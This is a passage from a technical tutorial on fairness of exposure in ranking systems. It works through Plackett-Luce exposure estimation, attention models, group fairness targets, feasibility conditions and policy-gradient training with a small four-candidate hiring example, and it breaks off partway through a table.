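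Jolly and Xavier (2026), in *Rank-Conditioned Sample Reuse for the Plackett–Luce Best-of-K Objective*, solve a related problem with such an integral and note that they have no proven error bound for a fixed Q. In practice, one can double Q and check whether the answer changes. For A1 at rank 4, ten evenly spaced points already give 0.130 instead of 0.133.

### Sampling whole rankings

The simplest method for long lists is to draw N rankings, note the position weight that each item gets in each of them, and take the average. The standard error is σ / √N, where σ is the standard deviation of the item's weight from one ranking to the next. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, one needs

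N = (1.96 · σ / m)²

A1's weight has a standard deviation of 0.225, so a margin of 0.01 requires about 1,940 rankings. Weights between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so 9,604 rankings are enough for this margin for any item in a list of any length.

Group A's mean exposure varies less than a single candidate's because A1 often rises when A2 falls, so estimating it to the same margin takes only 555 rankings. Estimating the gap between the two group means takes 2,220, because group B loses whatever exposure group A gains in a ranking, which makes the gap vary twice as much as either mean. With 100 rankings per query, the number used in *Towards Group-aware Search Success*, the estimate of the true gap, 0.113, has a standard error of 0.024. That is precise enough to detect the gap but not to distinguish 0.11 from 0.13. Averaging over many queries reduces the error.

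Squaring an estimated gap adds a bias that averaging over queries does not remove. On average, the squared estimate equals the true gap squared plus the squared standard error, so even a fair ranker appears to have some disparity. Multiplying two estimates of the gap, each from a separate batch of rankings, avoids this bias because their errors are independent.

Sampling also gives poor estimates for items that rarely appear. If a candidate has a 1% chance of reaching the first page, a batch of 100 rankings has a 37% chance of missing them entirely. Estimating that 1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 rankings. Researchers still use sampling as a reference when exact calculation takes too much computation. *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking* (2026), for example, treats the average of 1,000 trials as the true placement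 probability. A probability estimated by counting over 1,000 rankings has a standard error of up to 0.016.

### Adding up the chances after each prefix

A sampled ranking contains more information than the final positions. At every step of the draw, the model knows the chance of each remaining item to come next, and plain sampling uses only the item that won. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* uses all of these chances. For each sampled ranking and each rank k, it takes the prefix, meaning the first k − 1 items, and gives every item its chance of being drawn next times the position weight:

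E(i) ≈ (1/N) · Σ over samples · Σₖ vₖ · P(i comes next, given the prefix of k − 1 items)

Here is the calculation for one sampled ranking, B1, A2, A1, B2:

| Prefix | Weight of the next rank | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1.000 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B1 | 0.631 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| B1, A2 | 0.500 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B1, A2, A1 | 0.431 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prefix-based estimate | | 0.919 | 0.586 | 0.167 | 0.890 |
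| Plain estimate | | 0.500 | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.431 |

Both estimates are correct on average, but the prefix-based one is exactly right for the top rank, which has the greatest weight, in every sample. For the top 10 of 100 documents, it covers 955 partial rankings per sample, while plain sampling covers 10. It requires computing N × K × n probabilities, which is only 100,000 for 100 samples of that size, using simple matrix operations that suit a graphics processor.

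More partial rankings do not always reduce noise, however. In the table, B1's estimate is 0.167, although its exposure is at least 0.431 in every possible order. An item's estimate stops growing once the item leaves the pool, while an item that stays until the end gains some probability at every rank, so its estimate can exceed 1. When the page shows all four candidates, this makes the prefix-based estimate noisier than plain sampling.

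There is a simple remedy. Each candidate stands at exactly one rank, so we can subtract the last weight, 0.431, from all four weights, compute the estimate, and add 0.431 back at the end. The average stays the same, but candidates who remain in the pool no longer collect the floor several times over. These are the numbers of rankings needed to estimate A1's exposure to within 0.01 at 95% confidence:

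| Method | Page shows the top two | Page shows all four |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6,900 | 1,940 |
| Prefix-based | 710 | 4,550 |
| Prefix-based, last weight subtracted | 710 | 130 |

When a page leaves some items out, the last weight is already zero, so there is nothing to subtract. This is the case in the experiments in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, which use the top 10 of just over 100 documents on average. Applying the formula to complete lists requires subtracting the last weight first.

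Estimating exposure much more precisely than the scores allow is of little use. Taturyan and colleagues prove that if no score changes by more than δ, the changes in exposure across m items add up to at most √(m − 1) · δ times the total attention on the list. The bound is loose, as the example of the four candidates shows. Changing their strengths from equal to 2, 2, 1 and 1 shifts each score by 0.347, ignoring a constant shared by all the scores, which does not affect exposure. The bound is then 0.60, while the actual change is 0.09.

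### Different models of attention

All the figures so far use the logarithmic weights of DCG. Other formulas assume different readers, and with the same strengths they can lead to quite different group ratios:

| Model of attention | Weights of ranks 1 to 4 | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 | 1.582 | 1.370 | 1.15 |
| Logarithmic | 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 | 1.393 | 1.168 | 1.19 |
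| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.117 | 0.758 | 1.47 |
| Logarithmic, only the top two shown | 1, 0.631, 0, 0 | 1.045 | 0.586 | 1.78 |
| Cascade | depend on the items above | 0.742 | 0.386 | 1.92 |
| Top place only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.00 |

Logarithmic weights fall so slowly that, on a list of 100 results, they assign more than three quarters of all attention to ranks 11 to 100. This is implausible because people rarely open a second page. The long tail also raises the minimum exposure every item receives, which makes exposure look more equal across groups than it is among most readers. For a list this long, it makes sense to combine the logarithmic formula with a cut-off.

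**Geometric weights** come from rank-biased precision, a metric in which the reader looks at the first result and then moves on to each next one with a fixed probability γ, so that vⱼ = γ^(j−1). Diaz and colleagues call γ the patience parameter. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) tries values from 0.1 to 0.9, and over that range the ratio in our example falls from 1.93 to 1.07. Depending on the γ chosen, an auditor could describe the same ranker as giving group A almost double the exposure or close to equal exposure.

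**A cut-off** sets the weight to zero below rank K. *Equity of Attention* (2018) combines it with geometric weights and also studies the case where the top item gets all the attention, as when a ride-hailing app offers a passenger a single driver. In that case, the exposure ratio equals the strength ratio, because only the first draw affects exposure.

**The cascade model** also takes into account what the reader has already found. After looking at an item, the reader is satisfied and stops with a probability φ that depends on the item's relevance. Otherwise they continue with probability γ. The chance that a reader reaches rank k is therefore

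γ^(k−1) · (1 − φ(r₁)) · (1 − φ(r₂)) · … · (1 − φ(rₖ₋₁))

where r₁ to rₖ₋₁ are the items above. If γ = 1 and the item at rank 1 satisfies 90% of readers, rank 2 gets a tenth of them, but if it satisfies only 10%, rank 2 gets nine tenths. If all items have the same φ, the model reduces to geometric weights with a patience of γ(1 − φ).

The cascade row in the table uses γ = 1 and sets φ to the candidates' relevance, 0.89 or 0.88. Nearly nine employers in ten then stop at the first candidate, and the ratio is close to 2. That may suit someone who needs one person for one shift, but a recruiter building a shortlist keeps reading after a good candidate, so φ should be much lower. The *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a public evaluation that used a cascade model to measure authors' exposure, with γ set to 0.5 and each document's relevance converted into a stopping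 probability.

Under a cascade model, the table of rank probabilities is no longer enough to calculate exposure, because the attention an item gets at rank 3 depends on which items are at ranks 1 and 2. Sampling still works, since each sampled ranking shows which items are above. The prefix-based estimate also works if vₖ is replaced with the chance that a reader reaches rank k, because that chance depends only on the prefix.

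Published fairness metrics also use different models of reader attention. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) includes some metrics with logarithmic weights, some with geometric weights, and the expected-exposure metrics, which use rank-biased precision or a cascade. The same ranker may therefore score differently on two metrics just because their models of the reader differ. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) uses geometric weights but notes that attention depends on website design and context, so another choice may fit better in a real measurement.

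If a site can run swap experiments, measured weights are preferable to any of these formulas. Even then, the user model may not fit every ranking. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) warns that actual exposure can differ from what the model assumes, and suggests a large user study of the rankings where this happens.

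## Choosing a target for each group and checking that it can be reached

With strengths of 2, 2, 1 and 1, group A has a mean exposure of 0.697 and group B has 0.584. To decide whether that is fair, we need a target, which is a rule for how much exposure each group should get. Researchers have proposed several. This is what they give for the four candidates, whose relevances are 0.89 in group A and 0.88 in group B:

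| Target | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mean exposure | 0.640 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 0.644 | 0.637 | 1.011 | 0.043 |
| Clicks proportional to merit | 0.640 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Equal exposure for equal relevance, 0.89 and 0.88 in separate grades | 0.815 | 0.465 | 1.752 | infinite |
| Equal exposure for equal relevance, all four in one grade | 0.640 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0 |

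The last column shows how much higher the scores of A1 and A2 must be than those of B1 and B2 for a Plackett-Luce model to meet the target.

### Equal mean exposure

The simplest target is E(A) = E(B), which Singh and Joachims call demographic parity. It does not depend on relevance, so prejudice in the relevance labels cannot distort it.

For the same reason, the target can greatly reduce ranking quality. In their example with six applicants, it lowers DCG by only 0.4%. They then imagine that the three women have relevances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The target still leads to the same ranking policy, so about every second place goes to someone whom hardly any employer wants. Among our four candidates, the loss would rise from 0.15% to 21% if the relevance of B1 and B2 fell from 0.88 to 0.02.

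Diaz and colleagues define group targets with total exposure instead of the mean. The two differ when the groups have different sizes. If a third candidate, B3, joins group B, equal means give both groups an average of 0.590 per candidate, while equal totals give group A an average of 0.737 and group B an average of 0.491. For job applicants the mean seems the better choice, since each person needs a chance of being seen. A total makes more sense for image search, where the overall share of women and men that viewers see is what matters. Diaz and colleagues also allow unequal totals, such as totals proportional to each group's share of the population.

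### Exposure in proportion to merit

Merit is the function of relevance to which exposure should be proportional. With M(G) for the mean merit of a group, the target is

E(A) / M(A) = E(B) / M(B)

If merit equals relevance, the ratio of exposures should be 0.89 / 0.88 = 1.011, so a small difference in relevance leads to an equally small difference in exposure.

Other merit functions are possible, such as the square or the square root of relevance, both of which Singh and Joachims (2019) mention. For relevances of 0.9 and 0.3, the merit ratio is 3 with plain relevance, 9 with the square and 1.73 with the square root. The choice depends on how strongly one wants to reward a better candidate, so no experiment can determine which function is right.

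The main objection to this target is that merit may reflect past discrimination. Suppose all four candidates are equally qualified, but one employer in five never invites anyone from group B. The relevance of B1 and B2 is then 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.712, so the target gives them 80% of the exposure of A1 and A2. Employers who see them are also only 80% as likely to invite them, so the prejudice counts twice and they get 64% as many interviews. They would get 80% as many with equal exposure, and would need 1.25 times as much exposure as group A to get equal interviews. Singh and Joachims leave this problem aside.

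Errors in a model's relevance estimates can do similar harm. In Singh and Joachims's 2019 simulation, each of 100 queries had ten documents, on average eight from a majority group and two from a minority. A document's relevance was the sum of two features, capped at 5, but the researchers replaced one feature with zero for minority documents. They then estimated relevance with a linear regression and applied their 2018 method to the estimates. The more weight they gave to fairness, the less fair the rankings became, because the method's target was based on incorrect estimates of merit.

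### Clicks in proportion to merit

People on a job site need interviews more than they need views. Singh and Joachims therefore offer a third target, which they call the disparate impact constraint. They assume that an item's chance of a click is its exposure times its relevance u(i), and require each group's mean clicks to be proportional to its mean relevance. Written out, the quantity that must be equal for both groups is

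Σ u(i) · E(i) / Σ u(i), summed over the items i in the group

This is an average of exposure that gives more weight to more relevant members. If all members of a group are equally relevant, it equals the group's mean exposure, which is why this target coincides with equal mean exposure in the table.

The two targets differ when relevance varies within a group. Suppose A1 has a relevance of 0.9, A2 has 0.5, and B1 and B2 have 0.7 each. Both groups get the same mean exposure if A1 gets 0.750, A2 gets 0.531, and B1 and B2 get 0.640 each. Group A still gets 5% more clicks, because most of its exposure goes to A1, the member employers prefer.

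This target is closer to what candidates want, but it relies on a model of clicks as well as attention. With the prejudiced employers above, it leaves group B with 80% as many interviews, so the prejudice counts once. It also does not work for individuals, because if each person is a group of one, the formula reduces to equal exposure for everyone. Singh and Joachims themselves doubt that this makes sense unless one wants a uniformly random order.

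### Equal exposure for equal relevance

The principle of Diaz and colleagues, that items of the same relevance should get the same exposure, leads to a target for each item. They imagine an ideal ranker that always places higher grades above lower ones and shuffles the items within each grade. An item's target is its expected exposure under this ranker. If h items have a higher grade than item i, and g items including i share its grade, then

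E*(i) = (vₕ₊₁ + vₕ₊₂ + … + vₕ₊g) / g

Nobody has to decide how much exposure each grade should get, and the reader loses no utility, since the ideal ranker maximizes it. But the target depends heavily on where one grade ends and the next begins. If 0.89 and 0.88 are separate grades, group A should get 1.75 times as much exposure as group B. On a five-point scale, all four candidates would probably share a grade, so the groups should get equal exposure.

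Diaz and colleagues warn that if grades are systematically lower for a group, such as underrepresented authors, that group will be under-exposed. In such cases, they suggest setting a target for the groups directly.

### Should everyone want the same thing?

All these targets assume that a view is worth the same to everyone. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that an established brand may care mostly about sales while a new one wants to become known. They let each provider put a value a on a view and a value b on a sale, so that

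gain = exposure × (a + relevance × b)

Each provider also has an expected gain, y, and the ranking is fair if gain divided by y is the same for every provider. Exposure proportional to merit is the special case where a = 1, b = 0 and y is the provider's mean relevance.

The formula gives less exposure to a group that values exposure more, unless the platform also raises that group's y. Suppose all four candidates have the same y and value an interview at 1, but B1 and B2 also value each view at 0.5. One unit of exposure is then worth 0.89 to an A candidate and 1.38 to a B candidate, so equal gains require mean exposures of 0.779 for group A and 0.502 for group B. A seller could therefore get more exposure by understating what a view is worth.

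Tu and colleagues tested the idea on data from Amazon, Google Local and a beer-rating site. They had no information about what real providers want, so they drew the values of a, b and y at random. On the musical instruments data, an existing method designed for fair exposure had an unfairness of 4,020 on the new measure. The same method had an unfairness of 0.285 when optimised for the new target, and their own best algorithm had 0.101. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from optimising the measure used in the evaluation. The experiment shows that a ranker can serve different preferences when they are known, but not that real providers have these preferences.

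Tu and colleagues suggest that platforms and providers negotiate y, and that merchants who pay higher promotional fees might expect more. That may be acceptable for brands, but between demographic groups it would tie fairness to the ability to pay, and their members rarely share a single preference. For people, exposure or interviews seem a safer basis for the target.

### When a group has no relevant items

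To train or audit a ranker, one needs a disparity, a number that measures how far group exposure is from its target. For exposure proportional to merit, there are at least three ways to write it. The table applies them to the fixed order with group A on top, first with the usual relevances and then with relevances ten times smaller:

| Form | Formula | Relevances 0.89 and 0.88 | Relevances 0.089 and 0.088 |
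|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (fair at 1) | [E(A)/M(A)] / [E(B)/M(B)] | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Difference (fair at 0) | E(A)/M(A) − E(B)/M(B) | 0.387 | 3.87 |
| Squared product (fair at 0) | [E(B)·M(A) − E(A)·M(B)]² | 0.092 | 0.0009 |

Singh and Joachims used the ratio in 2018 and a version of the difference in 2019, but neither works if a group's merit is zero. Oosterhuis introduced the product form, for pairs of items, because many items in the usual datasets have no relevance.

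The product form avoids the division, but it implies that an item without merit deserves no exposure. If only M(B) is 0, the disparity is [E(B)·M(A)]², which is positive whenever group B gets any exposure. The disparity therefore cannot reach zero on a page that shows all four candidates, because each of them gets an exposure of at least 0.431. If both groups have zero merit, the disparity is zero for every ranking.

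The choice also affects which queries dominate an average over many queries, which are those with low relevance for the difference and those with high relevance for the product.

### One-sided penalties

Some merit targets are impossible to meet. If one document has a relevance of 1 and the rest have almost none, the rest still have to stand somewhere, and they get more exposure than their merit justifies. In 2019 Singh and Joachims therefore chose a one-sided measure. With H for the group with higher merit and L for the group with lower merit, it is

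Disparity = max(0, E(H)/M(H) − E(L)/M(L))

The disparity is positive only if the group with higher merit gets more than its share of exposure, so that group is unprotected when it gets less. In the example, group A has higher merit. If the ranker always shows B1, B2, A1, A2, exposure divided by merit is 0.523 for group A and 0.927 for group B, but the disparity is still zero.

Singh and Joachims rely on utility to prevent this, since placing better candidates lower makes the list less useful. In the example, however, the list loses only 0.3% of its DCG, so utility is a weak safeguard. Suppose women are slightly better qualified than men for some job, but a model ranks them lower because its features capture their experience badly. The one-sided disparity would be zero, even though an auditor would want to detect this case. An error of one or two points in the relevance estimates can also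 reverse which group the measure protects.

A two-sided measure, such as the absolute or squared difference, protects both groups. It works well if the target is reachable, so it makes sense to check that first and adjust the target if necessary.

### One query or many

Suppose a site has a well-paid job and a badly paid one, and the same four candidates apply for both. The site always lists group A first for the well-paid job and group B first for the other. Both groups get the same total exposure across the two jobs, but the ratio of group A's exposure to group B's is 1.75 for the well-paid job and 0.57 for the badly paid one.

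Diaz and colleagues measure each query separately because a system that only has to balance exposure over many queries can make up for a shortfall by showing people in searches where they do not fit.

There is also a case for pooling queries. *Equity of Attention* deals with platforms such as Airbnb, Uber and TaskRabbit, on which people depend for income, and their earnings depend on their total exposure across all searches. Pooling also helps when a target is out of reach for one query, because later queries can compensate. A reasonable compromise is to pool only queries for comparable jobs. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out only if the average uses signed gaps rather than absolute values.

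### What a group mean hides

Groups can have equal mean exposure even when exposure varies widely within a group. A policy could rank B2 last every time, and rank B1 first 59% of the time and second otherwise. B1 would get an exposure of 0.850 and B2 would get 0.431, although they are equally relevant. Group B's mean would still be 0.640, the same as group A's.

Singh and Joachims note that, in their own results, exposure within a group falls from rank to rank as steeply as in the list they had called unfair. They suggest adding constraints for other attributes, such as race or disability, and in the extreme case for every individual. Plackett-Luce models have an advantage here because two candidates with the same score always have the same expected exposure.

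### Which targets are reachable

A group gets the most exposure when all its members stand on top and the least when they all stand at the bottom. With two groups of two, the ratio of A to B therefore lies between

(v₃ + v₄) / (v₁ + v₂) = 0.931 / 1.631 = 0.571 and (v₁ + v₂) / (v₃ + v₄) = 1.631 / 0.931 = 1.752

No policy can go outside these limits. A merit ratio of 1.011 is well within them. If the relevances were 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3 would be impossible, but using the square root of relevance as merit would lower the ratio to 1.73, which is just possible.

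The limits on the ratio depend on what the page shows. If it shows only the top two candidates, either group can get all the exposure, so any ratio is possible. Singh and Joachims also suggest adding candidates who belong to neither group. With four of them in the list, group A can hold ranks 1 and 2 while group B holds ranks 7 and 8, which raises the maximum ratio to 2.51.

For individual targets, there is a simple test. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022), in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings*, study the set of all exposures that some policy can produce. They call it the expohedron. Its corners are the exposures of the fixed orders, and every other point is a mixture of corners. For three items it is a flat hexagon, and for four it is a solid with 24 corners. A list of target exposures belongs to the set if

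- all n targets add up to v₁ + … + vₙ, and
- for every k below n, the k largest targets add up to at most v₁ + … + vₖ.

With four candidates, the largest target exposure can be at most 1, the two largest can add up to at most 1.631, and the three largest to at most 2.131. Targets of 0.9, 0.8, 0.45 and 0.412 can't be reached, because 0.9 + 0.8 is more than 1.631.

When a merit target is infeasible, Kletti and colleagues add the same constant to everyone's merit, choosing the smallest one that makes the target feasible. This is the same as mixing the merit target with equal exposure. For example, suppose A1 has a merit of 1 and the others have 0.1 each. Under proportional exposure, A1 would get 1.97, almost twice the exposure of the top place. A mixture with 73% equal exposure gives A1 exactly 1 and the others 0.521 each. A1 then has only 1.9 times the exposure of each of the others, despite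 having ten times the merit, but no policy can get closer to proportional exposure by mixing these two targets.

### Why suitable scores always exist

For a single query with freely chosen scores, a Plackett-Luce model can reach every feasible exposure except those on the edge of the feasible set, which it can only approach. This is true even though the model cannot reproduce the coin flip between A1, A2, B1, B2 and B1, B2, A1, A2. The proof uses the Gumbel noise from the sorting method.

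**Exposure is the gradient of a convex function.** Sorting the noisy scores s + G from high to low gives the largest position weight to the largest number, the second largest weight to the second largest number, and so on. No other order gives a higher sum of weight times noisy score. Now define the average of this highest sum:

F(s) = average over the noise of [ max over all orders of Σᵢ v(rank of i) · (sᵢ + Gᵢ) ]

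Hold the noise fixed for a moment. For any one order, the sum is a linear function of the scores, and its slope with respect to sᵢ is the position weight of item i in that order. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, and its slope is the slope of whichever function is currently the highest. Here that function belongs to the sorted order, which is the ranking the model draws. Averaging over the noise keeps F convex and turns the slope into the average position weight of item i. Hence

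∂F / ∂sᵢ = E(i)

If only the top place counts, F(s) is ln(w₁ + … + wₙ) plus a constant, and its slope in sᵢ is wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ), the chance that item i is drawn first.

**Every target inside the feasible set has its scores.** Take a target t that passes the test above with strict inequalities, and consider

H(s) = Σᵢ tᵢ · sᵢ − F(s)

The slope of H with respect to sᵢ is tᵢ − E(i), so the model meets the target exactly where H is flat. Since F is convex, H has the shape of a hill, and we only need to show that it has a summit. Number the items from the highest score to the lowest. F(s) is at least as large as the average sum for this fixed order, which is Σₖ vₖ · sₖ plus a constant. Therefore

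H(s) ≤ constant − Σₖ (sₖ − sₖ₊₁) · [(v₁ + … + vₖ) − (t₁ + … + tₖ)], for k = 1 to n − 1

Every square bracket is positive, because t passes the test. So if the scores move far apart in any direction, H falls without limit. Adding the same number to all scores does not change H. The hill therefore has a summit at finite scores, and there E(i) = tᵢ for every item. ∎

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, prove a general version for many kinds of noise and many problems besides ranking. They also show that the solution is unique, apart from changes such as adding the same constant to every score.

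The proof suggests a method for finding the scores. From any starting scores, it computes the exposures, raises the scores of candidates who get too little, lowers the scores of those who get too much, and repeats with small steps. The starting point doesn't matter because the function being maximized has no local maxima below its global maximum. For the merit target, the method gives A candidates a score 0.043 higher than B candidates, which makes an A candidate 4.4% stronger. Using the relevances 0.89 and 0.88 directly as strengths would give an exposure ratio of only 1.003 instead of the target 1.011.

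A simpler way to reach a group target is to add the same constant to every score in group B. Because F is convex, increasing this constant always raises group B's total exposure. As the constant goes from very negative to very positive, the exposure ratio passes through every value between its two limits, so a program can find the right constant by repeatedly halving an interval.

A Plackett-Luce model can therefore give every candidate the same exposure as the coin flip does if the scores of A1 and B1 are 1.52 higher than those of A2 and B2. The individual rankings differ, but the employer's expected utility is the same because it depends only on the exposures.

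The result needs the following conditions:

- **Free scores.** In practice, one model computes the scores for all queries from the items' features, and it may be unable to give each candidate the score they would need.
- **Fixed position weights.** Under a cascade model, the attention at a rank depends on the items above it, so the argument does not apply. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) adapts the geometric method to such a model, but not to Plackett-Luce rankers.
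- **The same weights for exposure and utility.** If one uses DCG for utility and a different formula for exposure, exposures no longer determine utility, and the best policy may be one that a Plackett-Luce model cannot produce.

Kletti and colleagues report that a Plackett-Luce ranker was far from the best trade-off between utility and fairness in their experiments. This does not contradict the result, because they fixed the model's parameters to the relevance values and varied only the temperature. They could therefore adjust only one number per query, whereas a Plackett-Luce model of 100 items has 99 free score differences.

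### The best possible trade-off as a linear programme

Many policies can meet the same group target, and some are more useful to employers than others. Singh and Joachims find the best one with a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The unknowns are the entries of the marginal rank matrix M, where M(i, j) is the probability that item i lands at rank j:

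maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ u(i) · M(i, j) · vⱼ

subject to: every row and every column of M adds up to 1, no entry is negative, and Σᵢ f(i) · E(i) = 0

The numbers f(i) encode the target. For equal mean exposure, f(i) is 1/|A| for members of group A and −1/|B| for members of group B. Dividing each value by its group's mean relevance changes the target to exposure proportional to merit, and multiplying the result by u(i) changes it to clicks proportional to merit.

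To see the programme at work, let relevance vary within the groups: 0.92 for A1, 0.86 for A2, 0.91 for B1 and 0.85 for B2. The group means are still 0.89 and 0.88. All the policies below give both groups the same mean exposure:

| Policy | Loss of DCG compared with sorting |
|---|---|
| Linear programme | 0.10% |
| Plackett-Luce, A1 and B1 4.6 points above A2 and B2 | 0.12% |
| Plackett-Luce, A1 and B1 2.8 points above A2 and B2 | 0.21% |
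| Coin flip between the groups | 0.44% |
| All orders equally likely | 1.01% |

In the programme's solution, A1 and B1 share the top two ranks equally, and A2 and B2 share the bottom two. This solution is on the edge of the feasible set, so the Plackett-Luce model approaches it as the score gap grows.

The site still needs actual rankings to show. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff, which *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) also uses, guarantees that every matrix of this kind is a mixture of fixed orders. The Birkhoff-von Neumann decomposition finds such a mixture:

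1. Choose an order that uses only positive entries of M.
2. Take the smallest of these entries as the probability of that order.
3. Subtract this probability from all the entries the order uses.
4. Repeat until the matrix is empty.

In the example, the order A1, B1, A2, B2 uses four entries of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each leaves only the entries for the order B1, A1, B2, A2, so the site shows each order half the time. If the page has room for only k items, M has k columns. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* proves that one can always add the missing columns and decompose the matrix as usual.

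Each step of the decomposition sets at least one entry of the matrix to zero, and a mixture of at most (n − 1)² + 1 orders always exists. That is 10 orders for four candidates and 9,802 for 100. Kletti and colleagues need at most n orders, because they decompose the exposures instead of the matrix. They start with the order that sorts the items by target exposure and draw a line from its corner of the expohedron through the target to the opposite edge. The target is a mixture of that corner and the point where the line meets the edge. They then repeat the procedure within the edge, which has at least one fewer dimension. On web-search queries with fewer than 100 documents, the linear programme and its decomposition took 31 seconds per query on a laptop, and the geometric method took about half a second.

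The geometric method also finds every optimal compromise between a fairness target and maximum utility. It starts at the target and moves in the direction that raises utility fastest, following any edge of the set it meets, until it reaches the sorted order. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (2024) extends this approach to groups.

A site with a short list of orders can also follow a schedule instead of drawing at random. Kletti and colleagues point out that ten flips of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, while alternating heads and tails always gives five. In their experiments, such schedules approached the target exposure faster than random draws.

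The linear programme gives a benchmark for what any ranker could achieve on a query, but it has two weaknesses as a way to run a website. It must be solved again for every query, and it takes the relevance estimates as given, so it cannot correct errors in a model's estimates for one group.

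## Training a ranker under a group exposure constraint

A linear programme corrects rankings after a model has estimated the relevances. Fair-PG-Rank, an algorithm Singh and Joachims introduced in 2019, instead builds the exposure target into training, so that the model's scores already lead to fair exposure. PG stands for policy gradient, an estimate, from sampled rankings, of how an average over rankings changes with the model's parameters.

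Training requires the relevance and group of every item. Afterwards, the model scores new items from their features alone. The site then samples rankings from a Plackett-Luce model with those scores, without solving a new optimisation problem for each query.

### From a limit to a penalty

Let θ be the parameters of the scoring model, U(θ) the average utility over the training queries and D(θ) the average disparity. The task is to

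maximise U(θ) subject to D(θ) ≤ δ

where δ is the largest disparity one is willing to accept. Singh and Joachims use the one-sided disparity, which counts only the excess exposure of the group with higher merit. To move the limit into the objective, they introduce a multiplier λ:

maximise over θ: the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [ U(θ) − λ · (D(θ) − δ) ]

If a model exceeds the limit, a large λ can make this value arbitrarily low, so that model cannot be the maximizer. If a model stays within the limit, the minimum over λ equals its utility, reached at λ = 0. The two problems therefore have the same solution.

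Singh and Joachims then simplify. They fix λ before training, maximise

U(θ) − λ · D(θ)

and measure afterwards which δ the trained model has reached. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training for utility, which they call PG-Rank.

### Gradients from sampled rankings

Training improves θ in small steps, using the gradient, which measures how the objective changes with each parameter. A ranker that sorts items by score has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged and otherwise makes items swap suddenly. In a Plackett-Luce model, the probability of every order changes smoothly with the scores.

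Write u(r) for the utility of a ranking r, such as its DCG. For one query, the expected utility is U = Σ P(r) · u(r), summed over all orders. Only P(r) depends on θ, so

∇U = Σ ∇P(r) · u(r)

For ten candidates this sum has 3,628,800 terms, and we cannot estimate it by sampling from the model because the terms are not weighted by P(r). But the gradient of ln P(r) is ∇P(r) / P(r), so we can replace ∇P(r) with P(r) · ∇ln P(r):

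∇U = Σ P(r) · u(r) · ∇ln P(r) = average of u(r) · ∇ln P(r) over rankings drawn from the model

This log-derivative identity is the basis of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The identity does not require a derivative of u(r), so u(r) can be any number we can compute for a finished ranking, including a utility measure that uses a cascade model of attention.

Disparity works in much the same way. Let H be the group with higher merit and L the other one, and define the gap of a single ranking as

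gap(r) = [mean position weight of H in r] / M(H) − [mean position weight of L in r] / M(L)

The disparity for the query is max(0, average gap), so its gradient is

∇D = average of gap(r) · ∇ln P(r) if the average gap is positive, and 0 otherwise

Both formulas contain ∇ln P(r). The logarithm turns the Plackett-Luce product into a sum, with one term for each rank: the score of the item placed there, minus the logarithm of the total strength still in the pool. Differentiating with respect to the score of item i gives

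∂ln P(r) / ∂sᵢ = 1 − (the chances that i had of being drawn at each rank down to its own, added up)

The derivative of ln P(r) with respect to an item's score is positive if the item was drawn early and negative if it was passed over many times. Multiplying each item's derivative by the gradient of its score with respect to θ and summing over items gives ∇ln P(r) with respect to θ. In a linear model, the gradient of an item's score is its feature vector.

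The whole algorithm is short:

1. Pick a training query and compute the score of every item.
2. Draw N rankings from the Plackett-Luce model.
3. Compute u(r), gap(r) and ∇ln P(r) for each ranking.
4. Average over the N rankings to estimate ∇U and ∇D.
5. Move θ a small step in the direction ∇U − λ · ∇D.
6. Repeat until the results on a separate set of validation queries stop improving.

### One sampled ranking by hand

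Suppose the current strengths are 2 for A1 and A2 and 1 for B1 and B2, and the model draws the order A1, B1, A2, B2. A1 had a chance of 2/6 at rank 1 and was drawn there, so its derivative is 1 − 2/6 = 2/3. The others are:

- B1: 1 − 1/6 − 1/4 = 7/12
- A2: 1 − 2/6 − 2/4 − 2/3 = −1/2
- B2: 1 − 1/6 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1 = −3/4

They add up to zero, as they must, because adding the same number to every score leaves P(r) unchanged.

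In this ranking, group A has a total exposure of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and group B has 0.631 + 0.431 = 1.062. With relevances of 0.89 and 0.88, the DCG is 2.2692 and the gap is 0.750 / 0.89 − 0.531 / 0.88 = 0.240. Over all rankings the model can draw, the average DCG is 2.2682 and the average gap is 0.119. This ranking is therefore slightly more useful than average, with a DCG 0.0011 higher, and twice as unfair.

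The next table uses these differences from the average instead of the raw values, for a reason explained below. It shows how the sample changes each score, before multiplying by the step size, and compares the result with the exact gradient over all 24 orders:

| Candidate | Derivative of ln P(r) | Change for utility | Change for fairness, λ = 1 | Exact change for fairness, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
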